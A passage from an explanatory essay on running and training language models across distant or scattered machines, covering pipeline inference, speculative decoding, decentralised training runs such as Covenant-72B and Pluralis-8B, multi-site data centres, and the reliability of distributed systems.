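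The network can also send requests around in groups, just as a data centre processes many in one pass. Scattered chips can therefore match the data centre's total output if about 12 times as many requests are open at once and there is enough memory for their contexts. A popular chatbot could easily meet these conditions, but one person with one long problem could not.

BloomBee does this by dividing a batch of 32 requests into two halves. A GPU computes one half while the computer sends the other, so each stage takes as long as the slower of the two activities instead of their sum. The gain depended on how slow the network was:

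| Bandwidth between machines | Change in total output from overlapping |
|---|---|
| 250 megabits per second | +5.3% |
| 125 megabits per second | +17.9% |
| 20 megabits per second | +39.5% |

On faster links there was nothing to gain, and BloomBee switched the overlapping off.

BloomBee makes the messages smaller with lossless compression, which changes none of the numbers. It separates the more repetitive byte of each 16-bit number from the less predictable one, because similar bytes compress better when they are grouped together. This cut each transfer from 416 to 313 kilobytes. On the 20-megabit links, compression alone raised total output by 18.4% or 13.2%, depending on which of the paper's figures is used. Compression and overlapping together raised it by 76.3%.

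A single user gains much less from compression. Sending one token's activations from an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 1 millisecond on a 60-megabit connection, compared with 20 milliseconds of travel time in the earlier example. Making the message a quarter smaller would save about a quarter of a millisecond. Compression helps a single user mainly when the model is reading a long prompt.

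Chen and colleagues say they aim for high throughput rather than low latency, for work such as processing large sets of documents overnight. With its improvements switched on, BloomBee produced 67 tokens per second on the 20-megabit network, 1.76 times as many as Petals. Those tokens were shared among 32 requests, so each request received about 2 per second. On a real network linking GPUs in California, New Jersey and Canada, BloomBee reached 108 tokens per second, or a little over 3 per request. It produced about the same total, 104 tokens per second, in a data centre without its improvements, though on different GPUs.

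### Drafting several tokens per trip

Speculative decoding reduces the delay by letting each trip produce more than one token. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens. The large model then checks them all in a single pass, which takes about as long as producing one token because reading parameters takes most of the time. It keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects and adds one token of its own, and the small model starts again from there. The acceptance rule compares the probabilities the two models gave each token, and it guarantees that the text follows the large model's probabilities, so quality does not suffer. When both models run on the same machine, speculative decoding usually makes generation 1.5 to 3 times faster.

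The gain depends on how often the large model accepts a drafted token. If it accepts each one with probability a, and the small model drafts g tokens at a time, a round produces (1 − a^(g+1)) / (1 − a) tokens on average. With five drafted tokens and a 70% chance of acceptance, the average is 2.9 tokens.

This would speed up the four-site pipeline for a single user. If drafting takes 10 milliseconds per token, each round takes 50 milliseconds of drafting and 122 for the trip around the sites. At 2.9 tokens per round, that is 59 milliseconds per token, or 17 tokens per second instead of 8. The same four chips in one hall would still be more than five times as fast, even without drafting.

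But each trip now carries activations for every drafted token. BloomBee's small model drafts a tree of alternative continuations, which adds more data. With 32 requests at once, the extra data can take longer to send than the saved trips would have taken. Chen and colleagues had the first machine discard unpromising drafts before they crossed the network, which removed 60% of the tree while keeping 96% of the acceptance rate. Even so, drafting raised total output by 12.5% inside the data centre and by 1% at 500 megabits per second. At 250 megabits per second, it lowered output from 95 to 75 tokens per second.

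The conditions in those tests were unfavourable to drafting. The slower networks were a local cluster with its bandwidth throttled, so bandwidth was low but each trip between machines was still quick. By the experimenters' formula, drafting starts to save time at a lower bandwidth when each trip takes longer, because there is more waiting to avoid. A single user on a long-distance connection with good bandwidth should therefore benefit more than the 32 simultaneous requests did.

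A different way to use drafting is to leave the large model whole in a data centre and put only the small one on the user's phone or laptop. Lyu, Irukulapati and Champati (2026), in *Speculation at a Distance*, worked out when this is worthwhile. Suppose that the large model needs t milliseconds per token, drafting takes d milliseconds per token, and a round produces E tokens on average. Without drafting, the data centre would need E × t milliseconds for those tokens. With it, a round takes g × d for drafting, one return trip over the network and t for checking. Remote drafting is therefore faster only if

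return trip < t × (E − 1) − g × d

This assumes that the messages themselves are small. For a large model that takes 50 milliseconds per token, and five drafted tokens at 10 milliseconds each, the longest return trip at which drafting still breaks even is:

| Chance that the large model accepts a drafted token | 50% | 70% | 85% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest return trip (ms) | none | 47 | 108 | 134 |

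At 50% acceptance, drafting from a distance would be slower even if the network added no delay. Lyu and colleagues use illustrative round-trip times of 60 milliseconds for a 4G phone and 80 for a connection between regions, so this model would need a good drafter for either. A faster large model leaves less time for the round trip. At 20 milliseconds per token, even 90% acceptance allows only 24 milliseconds.

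A data centre that does no drafting is also a weak baseline. If the server has room for the small model too, it can do the same drafting and checking without any network trips. Simple remote drafting is therefore slower for a single user than keeping both models together, whatever the acceptance rate.

Another version keeps drafting while the previous batch is in transit. It can be faster than the server only if the return trip is shorter than the time spent drafting one batch (50 milliseconds in this example) and rejections don't waste too much of the work done in advance. On long-distance connections, the return trip is usually too long. Lyu and colleagues point to measurements of one such system, SpecEdge. On a short connection, it took 36.5 milliseconds per token, compared with 42.4 for both models together. With a return trip of 65 milliseconds, it took 44.5, which was slower than both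 models together.

Remote drafting does increase capacity. The data centre no longer spends time on drafting, so if there are enough users to keep it busy, it can serve 1 + g × d / t times as many at the same speed, or twice as many in this example. Like overlapping, it raises total output more reliably than it speeds up each user's answers. The analysis assumes fixed processing times and no queues, so a real server would gain less.

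Engineers have greatly reduced the data a device must send for remote drafting. In the original form, the device sends the small model's probabilities for every word in its vocabulary, about 402 kilobytes for four drafted tokens. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed LLM Inference via Communication-Efficient Speculative Decoding*, cut this to 24 bytes by keeping a second copy of the small model on the server, so that the server can calculate the probabilities itself. With a round trip of 20 milliseconds, their method ran 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast as the large model alone, even on a 1-megabit connection. But a server with its own copy of the small model could also do the drafting, which would be faster still if Lyu and colleagues' argument holds. Shin and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

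While the device waits for a reply, AceSpec prepares continuations for the most likely rejections, so after a rejection the device can usually look up a continuation quickly instead of drafting a new one. AceSpec kept its speed on connections as slow as 50 kilobits per second. With a 70-billion-parameter model on the server, it ran 3.1 to 3.5 times as fast as the server alone, while simple remote drafting ran 0.8 to 1.5 times as fast. Both methods did worse with a 32-billion-parameter model that ran twice as fast to begin with, as the break-even rule predicts. With that model, AceSpec ran 0.98 to 1.75 times as fast as the server alone, and simple drafting roughly halved the speed.

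The larger gains are also partly due to a slow baseline. The 70-billion-parameter model produced 6.9 tokens per second on its four A100s. The fastest commercial service produces 150 tokens per second, or one in less than 7 milliseconds, which would leave no time for data to travel any significant distance. Zhang and colleagues also did not compare their system with a server that runs both models.

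### Machines in one home or office

Much of this delay disappears when the machines are in the same building. Suppose a message between two computers on a home network takes half a millisecond. With the same four H100s, a pipeline would spend 2 milliseconds per token sending messages and 42 reading memory, so the network would reduce speed by less than 5%. Tensor parallelism would still be a poor choice because its 640 hops would take a third of a second per token. Half a millisecond per hop is well above the 131 microseconds at which it stops saving time.

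*An Architecture for Web-Based Distributed LLM Inference* (Kitzberger, 2026) describes a pipeline of ordinary web browsers. Participants open a web page, and a central server gives each browser some of the model's layers according to what the machine can handle. With up to 10 machines on fast links, networking took less than 25% of the time, and most of the rest went on computing. The central server's own work took less than 0.15%. The browser that ran the last layer picked the next token itself instead of sending the scores for every possible token, which saved 75 megabytes of traffic per request.

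The system was slower than Ollama, a program that runs a model on a single computer. Browsers add their own overhead because they cannot use the fastest software for NVIDIA chips or move data directly from one machine's memory to another's. There is little reason to split a model that fits on one computer.

When a model does not fit in the GPU's memory, the owner of a single small machine can keep the parameters in ordinary memory or on a disk and load them into the GPU piece by piece. For a model with 175 billion parameters, this takes at least 11 seconds per token, according to figures that Sun and colleagues cite. Spreading the layers over several machines on the internet was at least ten times faster than this for models above 50 billion parameters. A split model can therefore be the fastest option for people with modest hardware, even if it is slow compared with a data centre.

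## Training one model at distant sites

When a split model answers a question, it must finish each token before starting the next. In training, the text already exists, so the chips can process thousands of tokens at once and start on the next passage while results from the last one are still travelling. Fixed delays of 20 or 100 milliseconds, which made tensor parallelism unworkable over the internet, therefore matter much less. Bandwidth matters more because the messages are very large.

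If chips at distant sites wait for every message, training produces the same model as it would in one building, but takes longer. Engineers can change the method so that the chips wait less, which shortens training but may make the model less capable.

### Why the standard method fails over home connections

In ordinary data parallelism, each site calculates changes to its copy of the model, called gradients. After every batch, the sites average the gradients and apply the average to every copy. The copies stay identical, and the result is the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch. But every site has to send and receive about one number per parameter for each batch.

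The estimate of 5,000 years for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which Epoch AI published in December 2025, follows from four steps:

1. The model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates.
2. For each update, a site uploads and downloads 671 billion numbers of 32 bits each, or 43 trillion bits in total.
3. At 60 megabits per second, that takes about 716,000 seconds, or 8.3 days.
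4. 235,000 updates of 8.3 days each take about 5,300 years, which Epoch AI rounds to 5,000.

By the same arithmetic, the largest model that home connections could synchronise in under ten minutes has about 600 million parameters.

Larger batches would mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a threshold called the critical batch size, adding text barely improves the update, so the extra computing is mostly wasted.

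### Training alone and averaging later

DiLoCo keeps the batches and drops most of the exchanges. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe it as two nested loops:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for H steps on its own share of the data. These are the inner steps.
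3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the old ones. The difference, Δ, is everything its copy has learned since the last exchange.
4. The sites average their differences and apply an outer update: new θ = θ − α × (average Δ), where α sets the size of the step. Every site replaces its copy with the result and starts again.

If α is 1, the new model is the average of all the copies. DiLoCo usually adds momentum, so each outer update also moves partly in the direction of earlier ones.

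With 500 inner steps, the DeepSeek-V3 example needs 470 exchanges instead of 235,000, and sending them takes just under 11 years. This is still too long, so developers also shrink the messages. Rounding each number to 4 bits instead of 32 makes the messages eight times smaller and cuts the total sending time to about 16 months.

A site can also send only the largest changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used SparseLoCo, which divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest changes in each. Each change sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block needs 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction.

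Discarding 98% of the changes every round would damage the model, so each site stores what it did not send and adds it to the next round's changes. This method is called error feedback. Suppose a parameter should change by 0.3 every round, but only changes of at least 1 are large enough to send. In Covenant-72B, the stored remainder shrank by 5% per round, so the total would grow from 0.3 to 0.59, 0.86 and 1.11, and the site would send it in the fourth round. The site therefore sends small but persistent changes late, and uses no bandwidth on changes that cancel out over several rounds.

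Streaming lets the sites keep training while they exchange one portion of the parameters at a time, so data flows continuously instead of in one burst. By the time the combined changes arrive, each site's copy of the model has trained a little further. Epoch AI estimates that DiLoCo, 4-bit rounding and streaming together reduce the strain on bandwidth by a factor of about 100 compared with the standard method.

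### What drifting apart costs

The drawback of these savings is that the copies drift apart between exchanges. After its first step alone, each copy has slightly different parameters from the others, so the change it calculates at step 30 suits parameters that no other site has. Averaging the changes from 30 separate steps at each site does not give the same result as taking 30 steps together, and the difference tends to grow with the number of copies and the time between exchanges.

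Charles and colleagues measured the cost by training models of several sizes, with 30 inner steps and carefully tuned settings. They compared the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, with that of standard data parallelism on the same amount of text. Positive numbers mean that DiLoCo did worse:

| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
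| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 335 million | −0.3% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 1.3 billion | −0.4% | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty rises with the number of copies and falls as models grow. At 2.4 billion parameters, training with two copies did slightly better than standard training. Charles and colleagues predicted that this would also happen in larger models, and runs with 4 and 10 billion parameters confirmed this.

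The improvement comes from the outer update, not from the copies drifting apart, since a single copy, which has no others to drift from, did even better. The comparison with standard training therefore understates how much separation hurts performance. Eight copies of the largest model in the table did 1.1% worse than standard training, but 1.5% worse than the single copy.

A difference of a percent or so matters because loss falls very slowly as developers add computing. Epoch AI calculates from these results that a run split across eight nodes would need 1.5 times as much computing to reach the same quality as a run on one. It then extends the pattern to 10,000 nodes. If every eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the computing needed by 1.5, training would need about six times as much as on one node (10,000 is about 8^4.4, and 1.5^4.4 is about 6).

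Epoch AI itself calls this extrapolation naive. The experiments used at most eight copies, and the calculation assumes that each further eightfold increase adds the same penalty. The true penalty could be smaller, since it shrank as models grew, or it could be larger, since the copies split each batch. If 10,000 copies split one of DeepSeek-V3's batches, each would get about 6,300 tokens per step, or three passages of the length that Charles and colleagues used. They found that DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than standard training, which would help, but probably not enough for thousands of copies.

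### Pipelines on home computers

DiLoCo requires every site to hold a whole copy of the model and the working data for training it. For a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, that rules out home computers however fast their connections are. A pipeline needs room for only a few layers on each machine, but training it means sending activations forward and gradients back across every split between machines.

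In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin calculates the communication delay for a model with 7.5 billion parameters and 32 layers. A passage of 4,096 tokens produces 67 megabytes of activations at each point where the model is split between machines, and these take 5 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. With one layer per machine, a single forward pass takes about 3 minutes. An RTX 3090, a gaming GPU, needs 0.04 to 0.07 seconds for its share of the arithmetic and would be idle about 99% of the time.

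Snewin's team at Pluralis makes the messages 100 times smaller by redesigning the model. Its Subspace Networks build every layer's output from a limited set of patterns that all the machines share. A machine can then send a short description of which patterns are present, and the next machine can rebuild the activations exactly. Each transfer now takes 0.05 seconds, about as long as the arithmetic. A machine can send one passage while it works on another, so it can compute most of the time.

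The compression itself loses nothing, but the limit on the patterns could make the model worse at learning. Snewin reports that models with 8 billion parameters perform about as well with the limit as without it. The team did have to hold some normally adjustable parameters constant before the compression would work with a more stable version of the model.

Larger models suit pipelines better, as the scaling relation from SWARM implies. If the layers in Snewin's example were twice as wide, the compressed message would take 0.1 seconds to send and the arithmetic would take about 0.2, so the GPU would no longer have to wait for the network on the same home connection. Larger models don't have this advantage with DiLoCo, because the size of an update grows as fast as the arithmetic per token.

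Pluralis combines the two approaches. Several machines hold the same layers, and software sends each passage to whichever machine is free, giving faster machines more work. Machines with the same layers train separately, so their parameters can diverge. To limit this, they regularly average a small fraction of their parameters in the background.

### What the actual runs produced

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 on up to 14 nodes of eight H100s each, using DiLoCo with 100 inner steps and 8-bit numbers. Lidin and colleagues report that the nodes trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then synchronised for 8.3 minutes, so they spent 82% of the time training.

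Covenant-72B, from March 2026, is about seven times as large, and anyone with the hardware could join its training. Each participant needed at least eight NVIDIA B200s, which are newer data-centre chips. At least 70 took part over the whole run, and an average of 17 contributed to each round. Since participants could be strangers, a validator tested their updates and chose which to include. Each round had 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time.

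That last figure is hard to reconcile with the connection speeds that Lidin and colleagues give, which are at most 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. Even after compression, an update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes. Uploading it would take nearly two and a half minutes, and downloading the updates of 19 other peers would take another ten minutes. The chips would be busy only about 60% of the time. The real connections were probably faster, or the limits applied to each GPU separately.

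Lidin and colleagues compared the finished model with others of similar size on benchmarks including MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. MMLU consists of exam questions with four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. ARC-Challenge tests school science. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text.

| Model | Parameters | Trained | Tokens | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
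|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | over the internet | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 7 billion | in one cluster | 2 trillion | 41.7 | 45.1 | 76.2 |
| Consilience | 40 billion | over the internet | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | over the internet | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| K2 | 65 billion | in one cluster | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
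| LLaMA-2-70B | 70 billion | in one cluster | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B roughly matched two models trained on single clusters, with less training text than either. Training at distant sites therefore did not cripple it, but the comparison can't show how much capability it lost, if any, because the models learned from different data. Covenant-72B finished its training on a higher-quality mixture that included worked instructions, which raised its scores on the harder tests. LLaMA 2 also dates from 2023. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as the kind of model people would have enjoyed in 2023 or 2024, and a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

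Training across distant sites does not always work well. Consilience, a model from Nous Research, has more than half as many parameters as Covenant-72B and was trained on slightly more text, but it did no better than guessing on MMLU. It used different data and a different training method, in which the nodes exchange compressed changes after every step. The scores alone are not enough to tell which difference caused the poor result.

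Fewer peers joined the Covenant-72B training run than its developers had planned for, so they had to extend the training schedule. When the loss stopped improving late in the run, they got it to improve again by cutting the size of the outer update from 1 to 0.65.

A better test of distance compares two runs that are otherwise as similar as possible. Pluralis has published two such comparisons. In 2025, it trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on consumer GPUs with 303 active participants, many with connections slower than 100 megabits per second. Snewin reports that the loss followed that of a centralised run, though the model was trained on only about 36 billion tokens, which is few for its size.

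In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a second, longer run, which trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The developers split the model into seven blocks of layers, and 330 contributor nodes took part, mostly consumer GPUs connected over the internet. The final loss was close to that of a centralised reference run. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens per second as H100s in one machine, so an undivided run on equally powerful hardware would have taken about 25 days.

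The term "contributor nodes" is misleading about who did the work. At one point in May 2026, the run's public dashboard showed Pluralis's own machines supplying 92% of the computing power and outside contributors 8%. The run is good evidence that pipeline training works over the internet, but weaker evidence that volunteers could do it alone. The network was also only about half as efficient as a better-tuned centralised system that the dashboard listed as a reference.

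Pluralis has since trained a larger model in a much shorter run. Its *What is Agora?* lists a 13-billion-parameter model from September 2026, trained on 62 billion tokens. The run mainly tested a new design in which participants pass activations directly to one another instead of through central machines.

The former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek set up Core Automation to develop new learning algorithms and automate its own research, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. In November 2026, the laboratory reported training a model across clusters about 9,000 miles apart, the longest distance between training sites, with slightly better results than standard training at equal compute. A signal needs at least 72 milliseconds to travel that far through fibre.

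This is less surprising given the results of Charles and colleagues, who also found that two separate copies could beat standard training. A single copy with the same outer update did better still. A run across distant sites can therefore outperform standard training and still do worse than the same method would at one site. To measure that difference, the laboratory would have to run its improved method at one site as well.

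### Reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges

In the runs described so far, the model learned to predict existing text. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts problems, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, which machines can do without exchanging data with one another.

The simplest version of the process works in rounds. All the machines produce attempts, the central cluster updates the model, and the machines wait for the new version before starting again. In *asynchronous* reinforcement learning, the machines keep working with an older version, often two to five updates behind, while the new one is being sent. The central cluster then learns from attempts that the current model might have made slightly differently, but slow transfers no longer leave the machines idle.

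Each machine downloads far more data than it uploads. A 50,000-token attempt is about 200 kilobytes of text, which a home connection uploads in a few hundredths of a second. A new version of a 32-billion-parameter model is 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and takes 17 minutes to download at 500 megabits per second. The machine can keep producing attempts during the download.

The 800-odd nodes of INTELLECT-2 worked this way. INTELLECT-2 also discarded every group of attempts that had all received the same score, because the model can learn only from differences in score within a group. The nodes therefore had to produce more attempts for each update, which shifted even more of the work away from the central cluster. Overall, the nodes used four times as much computing as the cluster.

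Pluralis has since applied the approach to consumer Macs. According to its *RL Post-Training on Macs*, the Macs exchange data only with a central cluster, which holds the official version of the model. The Macs can be an ocean away from the cluster, so a process that made them wait for each other would spend most of its time waiting, however well it compressed the data.

In these designs, distance does little harm because the part of training that needs constant communication stays in one place. INTELLECT-2 also started from QwQ-32B, a finished model, so most of its knowledge came from earlier training.

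Nous Research distributed the updates as well. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that the company did all the later training of a 36-billion-parameter model on nodes in different data centres, connected over the open internet. The model nearly matched the company's own 70-billion-parameter model. But it too began from another developer's finished base model, so the comparison is better evidence of that base model's quality than of the effect of distance.

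### One owner with many sites

A company with enough money can avoid both the waiting and the drift by buying bandwidth. In its plan for a 10-gigawatt training run, Epoch AI places data centres next to 23 gas power plants with spare capacity in the eastern United States and links them in a ring with 4,800 kilometres of private fibre. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and would take 100 days to train, using about 100 times as much computing as Grok 4's training run, the largest known at the time of the plan.

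The sites exchange full gradients after every batch, as in standard data parallelism. Epoch AI estimates that the run could use batches of 1.1 billion tokens before hitting the critical batch size. Training on 2,000 trillion tokens would then take 1.8 million updates, and each batch could take up to 4.8 seconds. Signals take 24 milliseconds to cross the network. Sending the gradients takes about another 200 milliseconds if neighbouring sites have connections of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

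Communication therefore adds less than 5% to the time per batch. Because the copies stay in sync, the finished model should be as good as one trained at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the computers.

In a smaller test, NVIDIA trained its 340-billion-parameter model first on 3,072 GPUs in one data centre, then on about the same number divided between two distant sites. The two-site run kept over 96% of the single-site speed. Two sites are an easier test than 23, but the result is close to what Epoch AI's calculation would suggest.

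The plan has drawbacks not counted in the 5%. Each link is another thing that can break, and the company would need permits in many states. A future training method might also need so much more communication that only a single large site could use it. For these reasons, Epoch AI expects companies to connect distant sites only when they can't get enough power in one place.

Some companies are already preparing to train one model at distant sites. According to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, from November 2026, Google intends to run a whole campus of buildings as one system, and Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to link clusters in different regions.

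### Distance or a shortage of hardware?

Models trained over the internet are far weaker than the best ones from large companies, mostly because they were trained with much less computation. The gap therefore isn't strong evidence that dividing an AI weakens it. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest internet runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about 1,000 times less than Grok 4. Covenant-72B, at roughly 5 × 10^23, falls within that range, and Pluralis's two runs from 2026 were much smaller.

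The losses from distance are modest by comparison. Pluralis-8B needed about 1.6 times as much computing power as a centralised run of the same length. Drift between copies raises the requirement by a factor of 1.5 with eight copies and, by Epoch AI's rough estimate, by a factor of 6 with 10,000. A network with both the 1.6-fold and sixfold increases would need about ten times as much hardware as a single site. The remaining factor of 100 would come from having fewer chips or using them for less time, and the same small collection of chips in one hall could not have trained a leading model either.

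The argument was about equal hardware, so only the first factor supports it. But the second factor limits what a scattered network can actually build more than the first does. The largest active network Epoch AI found, which trained Covenant-72B, had about 1/300 of the computing speed of a leading data centre.

Better methods can considerably raise the limit that bandwidth puts on model size. Epoch AI calculated that INTELLECT-1's developers could have trained a model eight times as large over the same connections by using 4-bit numbers and sending only a quarter of the changes. Covenant-72B has since come close to that size. A larger model also needs more training text, so making full use of the improvement would take 64 times as much computing.

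The chips for such a network exist. Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide, while the largest data centres each held about 300,000, less than 2% of the total. It is much less certain how many of them a network could attract. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulated proteins on its members' computers. At its peak speed, it could have completed a training run of 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough for a leading model of the GPT-4 generation. Bitcoin miners, who are paid for their computing, have built equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy an AI site of about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 operations.

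Training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, while the largest runs overall have grown fivefold per year. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up with the largest runs after about five and a half years, in 2031. Epoch AI thinks decentralised networks could keep growing at this pace for three to six years before they run out of machines to recruit.

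## Whether more parts mean more failures

Premise 4 of the argument is that every added chip, cable or power supply is another point of failure. This is true if the system needs all its parts, but a system with spares can be more reliable than any one of its parts, as long as the spares don't fail at the same time as the parts they replace.

### Needing every part or only some of them

Suppose engineers split a model across n devices with no spares, and each device works for a fraction a of the time. If the devices fail independently of one another, the whole model works for this fraction of the time:

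a^n

If a model needs all ten of its devices to run, and each works 99% of the time and fails independently of the others, the model is available 0.99^10, or 90.4%, of the time. It is unavailable for about 35 days a year, compared with less than 4 for a model on a single device.

Now suppose that every device has a spare holding the same layers. A pair fails only when both its devices are down, which happens 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01). The fraction for the whole model becomes

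(1 − (1 − a)^2)^n

For ten pairs, this is 99.9%, or less than nine hours of downtime a year. The system now has 20 devices that can break, but its downtime is a tenth of a single device's.

Spares are worth more if each can stand in for any device. A system that needs any k of its n devices works for this fraction of the time:

sum, from i = k to n, of C(n, i) × a^i × (1 − a)^(n − i)

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i devices from n. The table compares devices that work 99% of the time with devices that work 80% of the time, which might be realistic for home computers.

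| Arrangement | Devices | Each works 99% of the time | Each works 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten needed | 10 | 90.4% | 10.7% |
| Ten needed, each with its own spare | 20 | 99.9% | 66.5% |
| Any ten of twelve | 12 | 99.98% | 55.8% |
| Any ten of twenty | 20 | almost 100% | 99.94% |

With good devices, two flexible spares do better than ten dedicated ones. A network of home computers needs many spares, and whether they are flexible matters a great deal. But the formula leaves out the time a flexible spare takes to load the missing layers. A quarter of a 70-billion-parameter model is 35 gigabytes, which takes over nine minutes to download at 500 megabits per second.

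Spreading the same machines across many sites doesn't increase the number of chips that can fail, but it adds long cables and, on volunteer networks, owners who log off. It also removes some shared points of failure, such as the power supply and cooling that chips in one hall have in common.

### Failures that happen together

The 99.9% figure holds only if devices fail independently. If a tenth of each device's downtime comes from causes that also take down its spare, such as a power cut in their shared building, the model's downtime rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, slightly more than a single device's.

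A part that every device relies on lowers reliability in a similar way. If all ten pairs need one coordinator to assign their work, and the coordinator works 99% of the time, the whole system's uptime falls to 98.9%. Adding more devices cannot raise uptime above 99%.

Putting the spares on a different power grid protects them from a local power cut, but not from a faulty software update, which can stop every machine that installs it, wherever the machine is.

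Centralised services have shared parts too. On 3 September 2026, an outage at one data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, took down Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), it disrupted some of Grok's services for about three and a half hours. The company has separate interfaces for the eastern and western United States, but the outage affected both.

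Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, failed during the same hours. Anthropic rents all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. SpaceX apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, but Xinhua found no public confirmation that the outages had a common cause.

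ChatGPT also went down that morning. OpenAI attributed this to a routing error, while some users suspected that people locked out of Grok and Claude had overloaded it. Such an overload can take down a backup that shares no equipment with the service it replaces. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports As ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini Crashed* reports that the coding tool Cursor also had problems, despite using models from several suppliers, and blamed the simultaneous trouble at Grok and Claude.

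None of the companies published a detailed explanation, so we can't tell from the outage whether power, cooling or software is the weak point of a large site. Centralised services can still be reliable overall. A service with one outage of three and a half hours a year is available 99.96% of the time, far more than ten devices without spares would be, but that outage can affect every user at once.

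Spreading the chips across many devices doesn't prevent a single failure from stopping the whole service if another essential part stays in one place. CrowdGPT, a volunteer project, had this problem in December 2026, when its server crashed under demand. If every request has to go through one server, the service can't be more reliable than that server, however many volunteers lend their computers.

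Such parts are easy to overlook until they fail. During a Claude outage in September 2026, existing conversations were mostly working again after 36 minutes, but many people still could not sign in or start new ones. TechRadar's *Claude is down for many* (2026) reports that Anthropic advised signed-in users not to sign out. Cyprus Mail's *Microsoft 365, Outlook down for thousands of US users, Downdetector shows* (2026) reports that a Microsoft 365 outage in November disrupted the connectors that link OpenAI's and Anthropic's services to Microsoft's. Although the faults were in the connectors and not the models, an AI that needed a customer's Microsoft files could not do its job.

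Even a directory spread over many machines can become a bottleneck. In Pluralis's first public training run, all the machines used such a directory to find one another, and it worked less well as more of them joined. Snewin reports that the team solved this by giving each block of layers its own directory.

### Slow parts

A device can delay a system without breaking down. Suppose a request needs answers from 100 machines, each of which is slow 1% of the time. The chance that none of them is slow is 0.99^100, or 37%, so 63% of requests wait for at least one slow machine. The calculation is the same as for a system that fails if any part breaks.

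Machines slow down for ordinary reasons, such as maintenance, other programs competing for the same processor, or chips running slower to avoid overheating. In one Google service, 99% of replies from a single machine arrived within 10 milliseconds. For requests that needed replies from all the machines, the equivalent figure was 140 milliseconds, half of which was spent waiting for the slowest 5% of replies.

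The usual remedy is to send a second copy of a late request to another machine and use whichever reply comes first. Google tested this on requests that read 1,000 values from 100 servers. With the second copies, 99.9% of requests finished within 74 milliseconds instead of 1,800, and the servers handled only 2% more requests. As with spares, this works only if the two machines are not slow for the same reason.

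This is harder with a split language model, because the second machine needs the same layers and the conversation's stored context. In the four-site pipeline described earlier, a 500-token answer takes 2,000 steps, one per device for each token. If one step in a hundred takes an extra second, the one-minute answer takes 20 seconds longer.

Standard training is even more exposed to delays, because thousands of chips have to finish every step together. At least one chip is almost always slow, and the others have to wait for the slowest.

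Pluralis avoids some of this by sending more work to faster machines. Its routing software originally gave machines work as soon as they joined, to measure their speed. As a result, slow machines that kept leaving and rejoining got priority over fast ones, and the network's total output fell. The team fixed this by putting newly joined machines at the back of the queue.

### What theory rules out

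Two results in computer science limit what any design can do about failures. The CAP theorem, which Eric Brewer proposed in 2000 and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002, applies when a network splits into groups that can't exchange messages. The letters stand for consistency, availability and partition tolerance.

Suppose an AI agent runs at two sites and may spend $100 in total. The cable between the sites breaks, and each site receives a request to spend the $100. A site can refuse until the connection returns, but then it is unavailable. If both sites approve their requests, they overspend because their records no longer match. No software can guarantee both matching records and an answer from every working site while the network is split.

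The other result is from 1985, when Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that if messages can take any length of time and even one machine may stop, no deterministic method can guarantee that the remaining machines will ever agree on a decision. The remaining machines cannot tell whether a machine has stopped or is just very slow. They could wait for it for ever, but going ahead without it risks contradicting a message that is still on its way.

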